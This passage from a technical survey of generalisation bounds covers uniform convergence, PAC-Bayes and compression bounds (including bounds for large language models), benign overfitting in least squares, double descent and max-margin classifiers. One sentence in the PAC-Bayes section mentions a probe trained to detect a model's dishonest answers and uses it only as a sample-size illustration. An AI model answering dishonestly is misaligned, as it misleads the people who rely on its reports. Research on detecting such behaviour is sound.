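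A margin bound also fails here. The weight vector has length 6√n, so the margin is about 6/√n, and the ratio (R/γ)²/n stays near 0.89 as n grows. Classifiers that fit flipped labels had such a ratio in the previous section, but here noise in the inputs is enough to produce one.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, stopping when the output for the right class exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the training images. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images. Two published bounds based on the sizes of the weights rose as n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there was more data. With ten times as many images, the error fell to 37% of its previous value while the bounds grew nearly fivefold. These runs updated the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved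 better with larger batches.

In another experiment the two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and a wide network learned to separate them well. The researchers then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. This again gave a sample as probable as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. So the effect also occurs without the artificial noise coordinates of the linear example.

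The theorem rules out two-sided uniform convergence for unregularised training in these examples. It does not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far average error exceeds training error. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the one-sided bound is the one that matters, because guaranteeing good predictions requires showing that bad classifiers seldom have low training error. The reversed sample is instead a case where a good classifier has high error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the restriction but answer that existing proof techniques all, in effect, bound the two-sided quantity.

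### Bounds computed from the predictor alone

Bartlett and Long have a negative result of their own, which does concern guarantees of good prediction. It addresses whether a bound on the *excess error*, the average error minus the best possible, can be accurate for the minimum-norm interpolator when it is computed from only the learned predictor, the sample size n and the confidence level.

They compare two distributions. In one, the inputs are Gaussian and never repeat, and the minimum-norm interpolator comes close to the best possible error. In the other, all inputs come from a fixed finite list whose length is proportional to n. If, for example, the list has n entries and the training set consists of n draws from it, about 37% of the entries appear exactly once. At each of these, the interpolator predicts the single noisy label it was trained on. A fresh label has its own noise, so if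 the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error there is 2σ², while the best possible is σ². The excess error is therefore at least 0.37σ², and more data with a proportionally longer list does not reduce it.

Repeated inputs distinguish the second case from the first, but they can't be detected from the interpolator, because replacing the repeats with one input that has their average label leaves the minimum-norm solution unchanged. With a suitable adjustment of the label noise in the Gaussian case, the two distributions therefore produce statistically identical learned predictors. A formula that is valid in the second case must return a large number there, so it also does so in the first case, even though the true excess error in that case shrinks to zero.

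The theorem covers every such formula that is valid for a broad set of distributions and does not worsen abruptly with slightly more data, whether or not the formula's proof uses uniform convergence. It does not cover bounds that also use the training error, the noise level or knowledge of how the inputs are distributed.

### Changing what has to converge

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) gives a simple linear problem that shows both the failure and a repair. A few signal coordinates, each with variance 1, determine the label up to Gaussian noise of variance σ². A huge number of junk coordinates have tiny variances that add up to λ, so the junk parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular. An interpolator can therefore use the junk part of each training input to fit the noise in its label, which hardly affects predictions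 on other inputs. If λ grows more slowly than n, the average error of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches σ², the best possible.

The interpolator's weight vector, however, is long, with squared length about σ²n/λ when λ also grows. Some weight vectors up to that length have a gap between average and training error that grows without limit as n grows, so a bound that covers all of them is useless. Reversing the signs of the junk coordinates also rules out two-sided bounds for smaller classes. In the simplest case, where the labels are pure noise, an interpolator learned from the reversed sample outputs the negative of every label on the original sample. Its squared error on the original sample is 4σ², while its average error is σ². Any two-sided bound must therefore be at least 3σ², but proving that the interpolator is close to optimal would require a bound that approaches σ².

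Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, had already proposed getting around such results by applying uniform convergence to a *surrogate*. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels with the noise removed. It can't be computed from real data, but it can be used in a proof. The interpolator's average error equals the surrogate's average error plus the error added by fitting the noise. Two-sided uniform convergence holds for the surrogates, and a separate calculation bounds the added error. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions than those already known to make overfitting benign, but adopted the known conditions after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. Their proof can therefore use a two-sided bound for the surrogate, but not for the effect of fitting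 the noise, which is the surprising part.

Zhou and colleagues instead keep the interpolator and restrict the comparison to weight vectors that have zero training error *on the actual sample*. This excludes an interpolator of the reversed sample, because it does not fit the original one. Restrictions of this kind have been standard for noise-free labels since the 1980s, and in the junk-coordinate problem they also work with noise. Among all interpolators at most c times as long as the shortest, the worst average error approaches c²σ².

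Every interpolator is the shortest one plus a vector at right angles to all training inputs. If the interpolator is at most c times as long as the shortest, the added vector has a squared length of at most (c² − 1)σ²n/λ. New inputs have a variance of at most about λ/n in any such direction, so the vector adds at most (c² − 1)σ² to the shortest interpolator's error of σ². An interpolator 10% longer than the shortest therefore has at most 21% more error in the limit. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact minimum.

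Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to Gaussian inputs with any pattern of variances. If B is at least the length of the true weight vector, then with high probability every interpolator of length at most B has average squared error at most

B²·E‖x‖²/n,

multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as n grows. Here E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of an input. In the junk-coordinate problem with large λ, this is (σ²n/λ)·λ/n = σ², so the length of the weight vector grows at just the rate that the noise requires.

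The expression is the square of the BR/√n from the previous section, but the constant now matters, because a factor of 2 would give 2σ², which cannot show that the predictor is nearly optimal. An earlier bound of the same form, by Srebro and colleagues in 2010, had a factor of 200,000·log³n. Koehler and colleagues also cover sets other than balls, for which the numerator is the square of the *Gaussian width*. This width is the largest product that a random Gaussian vector has with any member of the set, averaged over many draws. The wider result let them analyse interpolators that minimise the sum of the absolute weights.

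The new bound is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and Long because it uses the fact that training error is zero and limits average error instead of excess error. A bound of 0.26 shows that the excess is at most 0.01 if one knows that σ² is 0.25, but one cannot determine σ² from the learned predictor. The assumption of Gaussian inputs also excludes the finite list of repeating inputs.

Most predictors have some training error left, and *optimistic rates* are bounds that tighten as training error falls. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) gives one for linear regression with Gaussian inputs that holds for all lengths and training errors at once. Leaving out terms that vanish as n grows, it is

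√(average error) ≤ √(training error) + ‖w‖·√(E‖x‖²/n).

Setting training error to zero recovers the bound for interpolators. In 2022 Zhou, Koehler and others extended this to other losses using the *Moreau envelope*, a smoothed version of a loss. The envelope is the minimum, over all shifts of the prediction, of the loss after the shift plus a penalty proportional to the square of the shift. Training error under the original loss, together with a norm term, then bounds average error under the envelope. The theory covers maximum-margin classifiers, again with Gaussian inputs.

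These results allow a form of uniform convergence that is one-sided, restricted by training error, and has a sharp constant, for Gaussian data. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why it should fail for other data, but their proof depends on the Gaussian assumption. Length is also an imperfect guide to which predictor is better. When Zhang and colleagues fitted minimum-norm interpolators to MNIST, preprocessing the images reduced the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but increased the length of the solution from about 220 to 390.

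### Giving some predictors more weight than others

All the bounds so far treat the members of a class equally. An alternative is to leave the class as large as one likes but to state in advance which predictors one considers more plausible. Give each predictor w on a countable list a positive weight P(w), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the union bound, let the predictor w use up a share δ·P(w) of the permitted failure probability instead of an equal share. For losses between 0 and 1, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor on the list satisfies

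average error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(w)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound does not depend on the size of the list. P need not describe the truth or play any part in training, but the bound is poor if P gives the learned predictor little weight.

A natural choice of P gives more weight to predictors with short descriptions. If the predictor compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(w)) is at most about C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. Anyone can compute this *compression bound* by training a model, compressing it and measuring the file. But to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence from 50,000 images, the file can be no larger than about 1,400 bits, or 180 characters of plain text. With the 341 recordings used to train the probe for dishonest answers, the same guarantee requires P(w) to be at least about 1/46. In effect, the researchers would have had to pick the probe from a few dozen candidates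 named before they looked at the data.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, relax this by using a distribution Q over predictors instead of a single one. Q may depend on the data, and the guarantee concerns the average error of predictors drawn from Q. The formula gains a small logarithmic term, and ln(1/P(w)) becomes KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. If Q is P restricted to a region with a thousandth of P's weight, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9, however many predictors the region contains.

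For linear classifiers, the divergence can be related to the margin. Let P be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation s in every direction, and let Q be the same Gaussian centred at the learned weight vector w. The divergence is ‖w‖²/(2s²), which does not depend on d. If ‖w‖ = 1 and all training inputs have length at most R and margin γ, noise with s somewhat below γ/R changes the sign of few training predictions. The divergence is then of order (R/γ)², the same quantity as in the margin bounds.

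In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues from such bounds that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. In this view, a good learner combines a very flexible class with a mild preference for simple solutions. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with penalties that increase with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also pass through pure noise. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. Wilson also cites a 2022 compression bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. Researchers often obtain low bounds by choosing P with part of the training data and evaluating the bound on the rest.

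Weighted bounds distinguish true labels from random ones. By a counting argument, a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes typically needs at least 166,000 bits to store, so the bound exceeds 1, as it should. Networks trained on real labels can often be stored in far fewer bits. This answers the 2016 challenge to find a measure by which such large networks are simple, but it doesn't explain why training finds compressible solutions. Larger models seem more strongly biased towards such solutions, which Wilson calls a fascinating open problem.

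The argument is weaker for predictors that fit noise. Suppose there are two classes, a random 10% of the labels are flipped, and a predictor fits all the labels. The predictor then contains a record of which labels were flipped, which takes 0.47 bits per training point on average, whatever P is. The formula above therefore gives at least about 0.40, however large n is, and a sharper version for predictors without training errors gives at least about 0.28. These bounds are still informative, since guessing has an error of 0.5, but the best possible error on such labels is 0.1, so they cannot show that overfitting is benign in the strict sense of being almost harmless.

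Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier has the same problem. Deleting its million noise weights leaves a predictor that is easy to describe and has a good bound, but it is a different predictor. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original are nearly vacuous in their examples.

### Bounds for large language models

Language models predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and their loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next token. Early compression bounds for these models counted each document as one data point. There are far fewer documents than weights, so the bounds required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which ruined the text the models produced.

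Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token as a data point instead. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for *martingales*, sequences in which each new term may depend on all earlier ones, because tokens in a text are not independent. They obtained non-empty bounds for models of up to 70 billion weights, including LLaMA2-70B, with compression mild enough that the models still generated good text.

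In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues sharpened the inequality by using the measured variation of the loss. Their models are trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, storing each weight in 3 bits takes about a tenth of a natural-log unit, or nat, of description per training token. In their rough example with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the gap is at most 1.8, which guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45, compared with all 50,000 for guessing. As models grow, the ratio of weights to tokens stays constant, but the loss varies less and rounding the weights does less damage, so the bound improves.

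That is a substantial guarantee for a model with billions of weights, but it applies to the rounded and slightly smoothed model, and to fresh next tokens in the contexts of the training text. It does not cover new documents, much as the bound of Kharel and colleagues does not cover new inputs.

Other approaches remain much further from the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active inside a model instead of its weights. With the larger of its two calibration samples, its bound is 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, where guessing gives 15.62, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97. The GPT-2 Small bound is like choosing among 29,000 tokens instead of 50,000. With the smaller sample, that bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and so guarantees nothing. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) bases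 its bounds on surrogate models, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bases them on the quality of internal representations. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes bounds for models trained on automatically checked answers.

Few data points are enough when the weights P are well chosen and there is little to learn. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers learning only the text of a prompt while the model stays fixed. If P gives equal weight to all sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a gap of 0.1 requires about 11,000 examples. If P instead comes from a language model that gives sensible prompts a high probability, with a negative log probability of 2 nats per token, about 2,150 examples are enough.

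### Covers that depend on the data

Instead of assigning weights in advance, one can try to cover only the weight vectors that training passes through. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, bring the attempts into a common form. Up to constants, the gap is at most

√((C + I + ln(1/δ))/n),

where C measures the size of the visited set, for instance by the logarithm of its covering number, and I measures how strongly that set depends on the training data.

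The term I is necessary because the final weight vector alone is a set with covering number 1, which would make C zero even for a network that has memorised random labels. Much of the recent work refines C. Some researchers replace the covering number with a fractal dimension, and others use the branch lengths of the shortest tree connecting the visited points, which are small when training stays mostly in a few places. But nobody has a usable bound on I for the commonly used optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The survey, whose supervisors co-wrote several of the papers it covers, reports no numerical guarantees.

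A 2026 paper by Tuci and colleagues removes I by assuming *stability*, meaning that changing a few training examples only slightly changes the losses along the training path. Its bound on the expected gap shrinks with the cube root of the stability constant. If that constant falls as 1/n, a thousand times as much data reduces the bound about tenfold, compared with about 32-fold at the usual square-root rate.

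Stability is a doubtful assumption for predictors that fit noise. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, sketches a proof that one form of stability fails for minimum-norm interpolators even when their average error is close to optimal. This happens in the junk-coordinate problem because the interpolator reproduces each noisy training label exactly. If we replace a noisy example with a different one, the prediction at the old input returns to roughly the correct answer, so it changes by about the full amount of the noise, however large n is.

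## Least squares with more dimensions than data points (2018 onward)

A bound that holds for a whole class of predictors has to allow for ones that training would never select. Least squares can avoid this because a formula gives the one predictor that training selects. Substituting that formula into the definition of average error leaves a calculation about random inputs and noise. The calculation needs no cover or union bound, and the answer can be exact, including its constants. But it applies only to that predictor and needs assumptions about how the inputs vary. Several groups published such calculations in 2019.

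### The shortest weight vector that fits

Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns, and the labels as a list y. An interpolator is any w with Xw = y. A part of w at right angles to all the training inputs does not help to fit them and only adds length, so the shortest interpolator has no such part. It must have the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, and the requirement that it fit the labels gives n equations for the n unknown coefficients. If the training inputs are linearly independent, the solution is

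ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where XXᵀ is the n-by-n matrix of products xᵢ·xⱼ. With a single training input (3, 4) and label 5, the matrix is the number 25, the coefficient is 5/25, and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), of length 1. The vector (5/3, 0) also fits, but its length is 1.67.

Gradient descent on the squared error also reaches ŵ if the weights start at zero, even though the squared error does not favour short vectors. Each step adds a multiple of every training input to the weights, in proportion to the current error on that input, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs. With a small enough step size they converge to a least-squares solution, and ŵ is the only such solution that is a combination of training inputs. A different starting point can lead to a different solution. In the example, gradient descent from (4, −3), which is at right angles to (3, 4), ends at (4.6, −2.2).

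### Missed signal and absorbed noise

Let e be the list of noise terms in the labels, so that y = Xw\* + e. The formula then gives

ŵ = (the part of w\* that is a combination of training inputs) + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e.

So ŵ lacks the part of w\* at right angles to the training inputs, and it contains an extra vector that fits the noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the product of these two errors does too. The average excess error is therefore the sum of a squared bias term, from the missing signal, and a variance term, from the fitted noise.

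Hastie, Montanari and colleagues worked out both terms in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). In their simplest case, the inputs have d independent coordinates, each of variance 1. The signal strength r² = ‖w\*‖² is then the mean square of the correct answer, and σ² is again the noise variance.

The training inputs span a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. On average, this subspace captures a fraction n/d of any fixed vector's squared length, so the average missed signal is r²(1 − n/d).

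A rough argument approximates the contribution of the noise. Every training input has squared length of about d, and any two are nearly perpendicular. To fit a noise term eᵢ, the weight vector must include about eᵢ/d times xᵢ, which has squared length of about eᵢ²/d. Over n points this adds up to about σ²n/d. Because the inputs are not exactly perpendicular, fitting the noise at one point changes the outputs at the others, and the full calculation gives σ²n/(d − n) in the limit.

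In this section let γ stand for the ratio d/n instead of a margin. As n and d grow with γ fixed above 1, the excess error approaches

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

With n = 100, d = 1,000, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the missed signal is 0.9 and the absorbed noise is 0.011, for a total excess error of about 0.91. A predictor that ignores the data and always outputs 0 has an excess error of 1, so having more weights than points does not by itself make the interpolator accurate. Fitting the noise adds little to the error. Most of the error arises because 100 inputs determine only a tenth of a weight vector spread over 1,000 equally important directions, and it would still be 0.9 with noise-free labels.

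When the data are noisier, with σ² at least as large as r², the formula exceeds r² for every γ above 1, so always predicting 0 is better than using the interpolator.

### Double descent

For γ below 1 there are more points than weights, ordinary least squares misses no signal, and the excess error approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ). Putting the two formulas together shows how the error changes with d for n = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1:

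| Dimension d | Missed signal | Absorbed noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 105 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 146 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

(These are limiting values. For a sample of only 100, the true errors close to the peak are somewhat higher.)

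The error rises steeply as d approaches n and falls again once d exceeds n. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this shape *double descent* and proposed it as a general pattern in machine learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists forerunners going back to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues wrote about the same minimum-norm solution under its older name, the pseudo-inverse.

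In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's summary of a paper by Preetum Nakkiran gives a small example of what goes wrong at the peak. The true weights are (1, 1). The input (−1, 3) has correct answer 2 but label 3, and the input (0, 1) has correct answer 1 but label 0. With two weights and two points, only the weight vector (−3, 0) fits both labels. On new inputs whose coordinates have variance 1, its excess error is 4² + 1² = 17.

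If each input gains two more coordinates that don't affect the answer, the inputs become (−1, 3, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 2). Many weight vectors now fit the data, and the shortest is about (−0.25, 0.59, 0.49, −0.30), with an excess error of 2.05. The irrelevant coordinates let the interpolator fit the noise with smaller weights, but it still does slightly worse than always predicting 0, which has an excess error of 2.

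When n is below d, adding data can increase the error by bringing n closer to the peak at n = d. With d = 100, raising n from 50 to 95 increases the excess error from 0.6 to about 1.95.

The lowest error in the table is at d = 10, so the second descent there doesn't show that bigger models are better. But the problem in the table also gets harder as d grows, because the same signal is spread over more coordinates. Hastie and colleagues considered two situations in which extra coordinates carry information. In one, the correct answer depends on more features than the model uses, and the omitted ones act like noise. Adding features reduces this noise, and if there is enough of it, the lowest error can lie beyond the peak. In the other, every coordinate is a noisy measurement of a few hidden quantities that determine the answer. Extra coordinates then help as extra thermometers help measure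 the temperature of a room, and for natural choices of the settings the error keeps falling as d grows.

*Ridge regression* can avoid the peak. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², and the minimum-norm interpolator is its limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. With the best penalty, the excess error at d = 105 is about 0.29 instead of 2.05, and it rises steadily with d. At d = 1,000 the penalty makes hardly any difference. Hastie and colleagues prove that ridge regression with the best penalty never does worse than the interpolator when the variances are equal, and that cross-validation (choosing the penalty by its performance on held-out points) finds a penalty that is as good in the limit. With the noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, however, the best penalty is zero once d/n is large enough.

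Shah objected to the experiments of Belkin and colleagues. In one of them, they fitted linear predictors to random features of handwritten digits and chose the shortest solution whenever several fitted. The preference for short solutions therefore took effect only after the peak, and Shah found it unsurprising that the error then fell. With neural networks, the peak was pronounced only when each larger network started from the trained weights of a smaller one. The ridge calculation supports the objection for linear predictors, because a suitable preference for short weights, applied throughout, removes the peak.

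Shah nevertheless changed his mind about whether the phenomenon was real after experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. They found peaks in standard image-recognition networks as they varied the width, the training time or the amount of data. Most of these experiments used training sets with 10% to 20% random labels, and with clean labels any peak was quite small. The peak in the linear formula also depends on label noise, since the term that diverges at γ = 1 is proportional to the noise variance σ².

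### A case where fitting the noise is harmless

This example keeps n = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1 but changes the inputs. They vary with variance 1 in five directions, which alone determine the correct answer, and with variance 0.00001 in each of 100,000 others. This gives a hundred times as many dimensions as in the example with error 0.91. The setup is a version of the junk-coordinate problem of Zhou and colleagues, and it is simple enough to work out step by step what the interpolator does.

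The junk part of an input has squared length 100,000 × 0.00001 = 1, while the inner product of the junk parts of two different inputs is typically about 0.003 in size. The junk therefore adds 1 to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ and almost nothing elsewhere. A ridge penalty also adds a constant to the diagonal, so on the five signal directions the minimum-norm interpolator nearly coincides with ridge regression that adds a penalty of ‖w‖² to the total squared error, even though the interpolator has no explicit penalty and its training error is zero.

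Its excess error has three parts:

- The implicit penalty shrinks the five signal weights by about 1%, which costs 0.0001.
- Noise disturbs the five signal weights as in ordinary regression, which costs about 0.0052.
- The junk weights that fit the remaining noise add small random amounts to new predictions, which costs about 0.1 × 100/100,000 = 0.0001.

The total is about 0.0054. A statistician who knew the five relevant directions and ran ordinary regression on them would get 0.0053 without fitting the noise.

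Changing the junk while leaving the five signal directions alone shows what the result depends on:

| Junk directions | Variance of each | Total junk variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1 | about 0.1 |

In the second row, the implicit penalty has grown to 100, as large as n, and shrinks the signal weights by about half. In the third row, there are too few junk directions to spread the noise over, so much of it affects predictions on new inputs. Having many dimensions helps only if their total variance is small compared with n and the signal lies in the directions of high variance. If a correct answer of the same strength depended on the 100,000 junk directions, least squares would recover almost none of it from 100 training inputs.

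### Two effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version of this for inputs with any pattern of variances. Choose perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and list the variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Set aside the first k. The remaining directions have two effective ranks:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}

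R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If m directions remain, all with the same variance, both ranks equal m. If eleven directions remain, one with variance 1 and ten with variance 0.1 each, then r_k is 2 and R_k is about 3.6. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

The first rank determines where to divide signal from junk. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. When r_k is this large, no single remaining direction stands out, and together they act on the training points like a uniform ridge penalty. The second rank measures how thinly the noise can spread over them. The theorem states that the absorbed noise is, up to constant factors in both directions,

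σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}).

The term k\*/n accounts for the usual error in estimating k\* weights from n noisy points, and n/R_{k\*} accounts for the error from fitting the rest of the noise. If k\* exceeds a certain fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

In the favourable example k\* is 5 and R₅ is 100,000, so the expression is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.001) = 0.0051, close to the direct calculation. The paper leaves its constants unspecified, so this check tests the form of the theorem more than its use as a numerical guarantee.

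The loss from missed signal is small only under a separate condition, that r₀ is small relative to n. Bartlett and colleagues bound this loss by a constant times ‖w\*‖²λ₁ times the larger of √(r₀/n) and r₀/n, apart from a term for the confidence level. With 1,000 equal variances and 100 points, r₀/n is 10 and the bound is useless, as it should be. In the favourable example, r₀ is 6 and the bound is about 0.24 even with its constant set to 1, while the true loss is 0.0001. Some limit on r₀ is still necessary, because if r₀ exceeds n by much more than a logarithmic factor, there is always some w\* for which the interpolator does badly.

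For overfitting to be benign, the variances must have a small sum compared with n and a long tail of small, similar values. These requirements are hard to meet together. If there are infinitely many directions and λ_k = 1/k², the variances beyond the kth add up to about 1/k, so r_k is about k. It reaches bn only when k is about bn, so k\* grows in proportion to n and the absorbed noise never falls below a constant fraction of σ², however large n is. If λ_k = 1/k instead, the sum is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues show that, among variances that fall as a power of k times a power of ln k, only those of the form 1/(k·(ln k)^β) with β above 1 are benign.

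When the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n, benign cases are much more common. The variances may even fall exponentially, as long as the inputs also contain a little noise of equal variance in every direction. The total variance of this noise must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Without this added noise, the interpolator would have to fit the label noise with directions that also matter for prediction.

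The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Koehler and colleagues used uniform convergence to derive similar conditions for Gaussian inputs and any norm.

### Classification and the maximum margin

For labels of +1 and −1, if some linear classifier fits the training set, gradient descent on the logistic loss also favors a particular solution. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin. No formula gives this classifier, so the algebra used for least squares does not apply. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, used a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes to replace the problem with a simpler one that has the same limiting margin and error. They assumed Gaussian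 inputs and let the probability of the label +1 depend on w\*·x.

Regression needs n dimensions to fit n training points perfectly. A classifier needs fewer, because it only has to get the sign right at each point. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that it needs about n/2 dimensions when the labels are random. It needs even fewer when the labels depend on the inputs.

With equal variances, the error of the maximum-margin classifier rises steadily with d/n beyond this threshold and approaches 50%. Simulations with d = 800 matched the predicted curves closely. The error has no second descent, partly because a classification error cannot exceed 1 and so cannot peak at infinity.

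The margin rises along with the error, the opposite of what margin theory would lead one to expect. To see why, suppose that n training inputs, each of length √d, are exactly perpendicular. Multiplying each input by its label, adding the results and scaling the sum to length 1 gives a classifier with a margin of √(d/n) for *any* labels, even random ones, so a large margin in high dimension is no sign of a real pattern. Relative to the length of the inputs, the margin is only 1/√n, about as small as with the flipped labels earlier. Montanari and colleagues found that a standard margin bound never falls below 1 in their equal-variance examples, even without its leading factor of 4.

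Adding features does help if the labels depend on features the classifier lacks. In one set of runs with 400 training points, 800 features contributed equally to the label, and the classifier used only the first d. Its error fell until d reached 800 and then rose. With features computed by a random, untrained layer of a neural network, the error kept falling up to the largest number of features tested.

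### Most interpolators are worse

If nearly all interpolators predicted well, it would hardly matter whether training found a short or large-margin one. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied whether this is so by picking a linear classifier uniformly at random from all those that fit the training set. Their inputs come either from two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, or from a single cloud with noisy labels. The signal strength stays fixed while n and d grow together, with n/d small.

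They proved that all but an exponentially small share of the fitting classifiers have almost the same error. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, gradient descent had clearly lower error than this typical value at every ratio n/d they tried, and so did a method that maximises the average output in the direction of the correct label. Classifiers as good as those two are therefore exponentially rare among those that fit.

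Suppose each class has a mean at distance 1 from the origin and variance 1 in every direction, with n = 300 training points in d = 3,000 dimensions. The best possible classifier errs on 16% of new inputs. Solving Chen and El Alaoui's equations gives an error of about 47% for a typical interpolator, barely better than guessing. A linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, usually also fits all 300 points, and it errs on 38% of new inputs.

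The typical interpolator predicts poorly because the training data leave most of it undetermined. About nine tenths of its squared length is orthogonal to every training input, and that component adds only noise to predictions on new inputs. Removing it leaves all training outputs unchanged and lowers the error to roughly 41%. Gradient descent started from zero never introduces this component.

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney concluded in 2021 that good classifiers are abundant among interpolators. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to a condition in the earlier analysis that holds only if the distance between the two classes grows with the dimension. Typical interpolators predict well when the classes are that far apart. The gap also closes as n/d rises, because the data then determine more of the weight vector.

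### Other norms

Length is only one measure of the size of w. The ℓ_p norm of w is the pth root of |w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p. It is the ordinary length when p = 2 and the sum of the absolute weights when p = 1, and it approaches the largest absolute weight as p goes to infinity. The choice of norm matters in practice because Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent for training neural networks, selects the interpolator with the smallest ℓ_∞ norm in some settings.

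Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that overfitting can be benign for every p-norm with p above 1, without assuming Gaussian inputs. As in the five-direction example, a few coordinates carry the signal and m junk coordinates have a small common variance s². They fix the signal weights, then find how large the junk weights must be to fit the residuals. With many junk coordinates, this size is nearly proportional to the square root of the sum of squared residuals for every such p. The interpolator's signal weights therefore nearly minimise squared error, as in ordinary regression.

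The conditions depend on the norm. For p = 2, the total junk variance ms² must be much smaller than n, and m must be much larger than n, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. For the ℓ_∞ norm, m²s² must be much smaller than n. With 100 points and 100,000 junk coordinates, the variance of each coordinate must be well below 0.001 for p = 2 and well below 0.00000001 for ℓ_∞. The junk variance in the favourable example is 0.00001, which is small enough only for p = 2.

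For p = 1 the result can fail. Barzilai and Shamir take random inputs with a signal coordinate of +1 or −1 and junk coordinates of +s or −s, and set the true weight vector to zero. If d exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, every pattern of n signs is likely to occur among the junk coordinates. The smallest weight norm that fits the residuals is then proportional to the *largest* residual, and the interpolator chooses the signal weight that minimizes this residual.

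Minimising the largest residual is a fragile way to estimate the signal weight, because the result depends only on the two most extreme values. Suppose that five labels, each multiplied by the sign of the first coordinate, are 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Least squares sets the signal weight to their mean, 0.2. Minimising the largest residual sets it to the midpoint of the extremes, 0.4, and adding any number of points between −0.1 and 0.9 would not change it. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for a suitable noise distribution, the excess error is with probability at least 1/5 no smaller than σ²·ln n/9, a bound that grows with the number of data points n.

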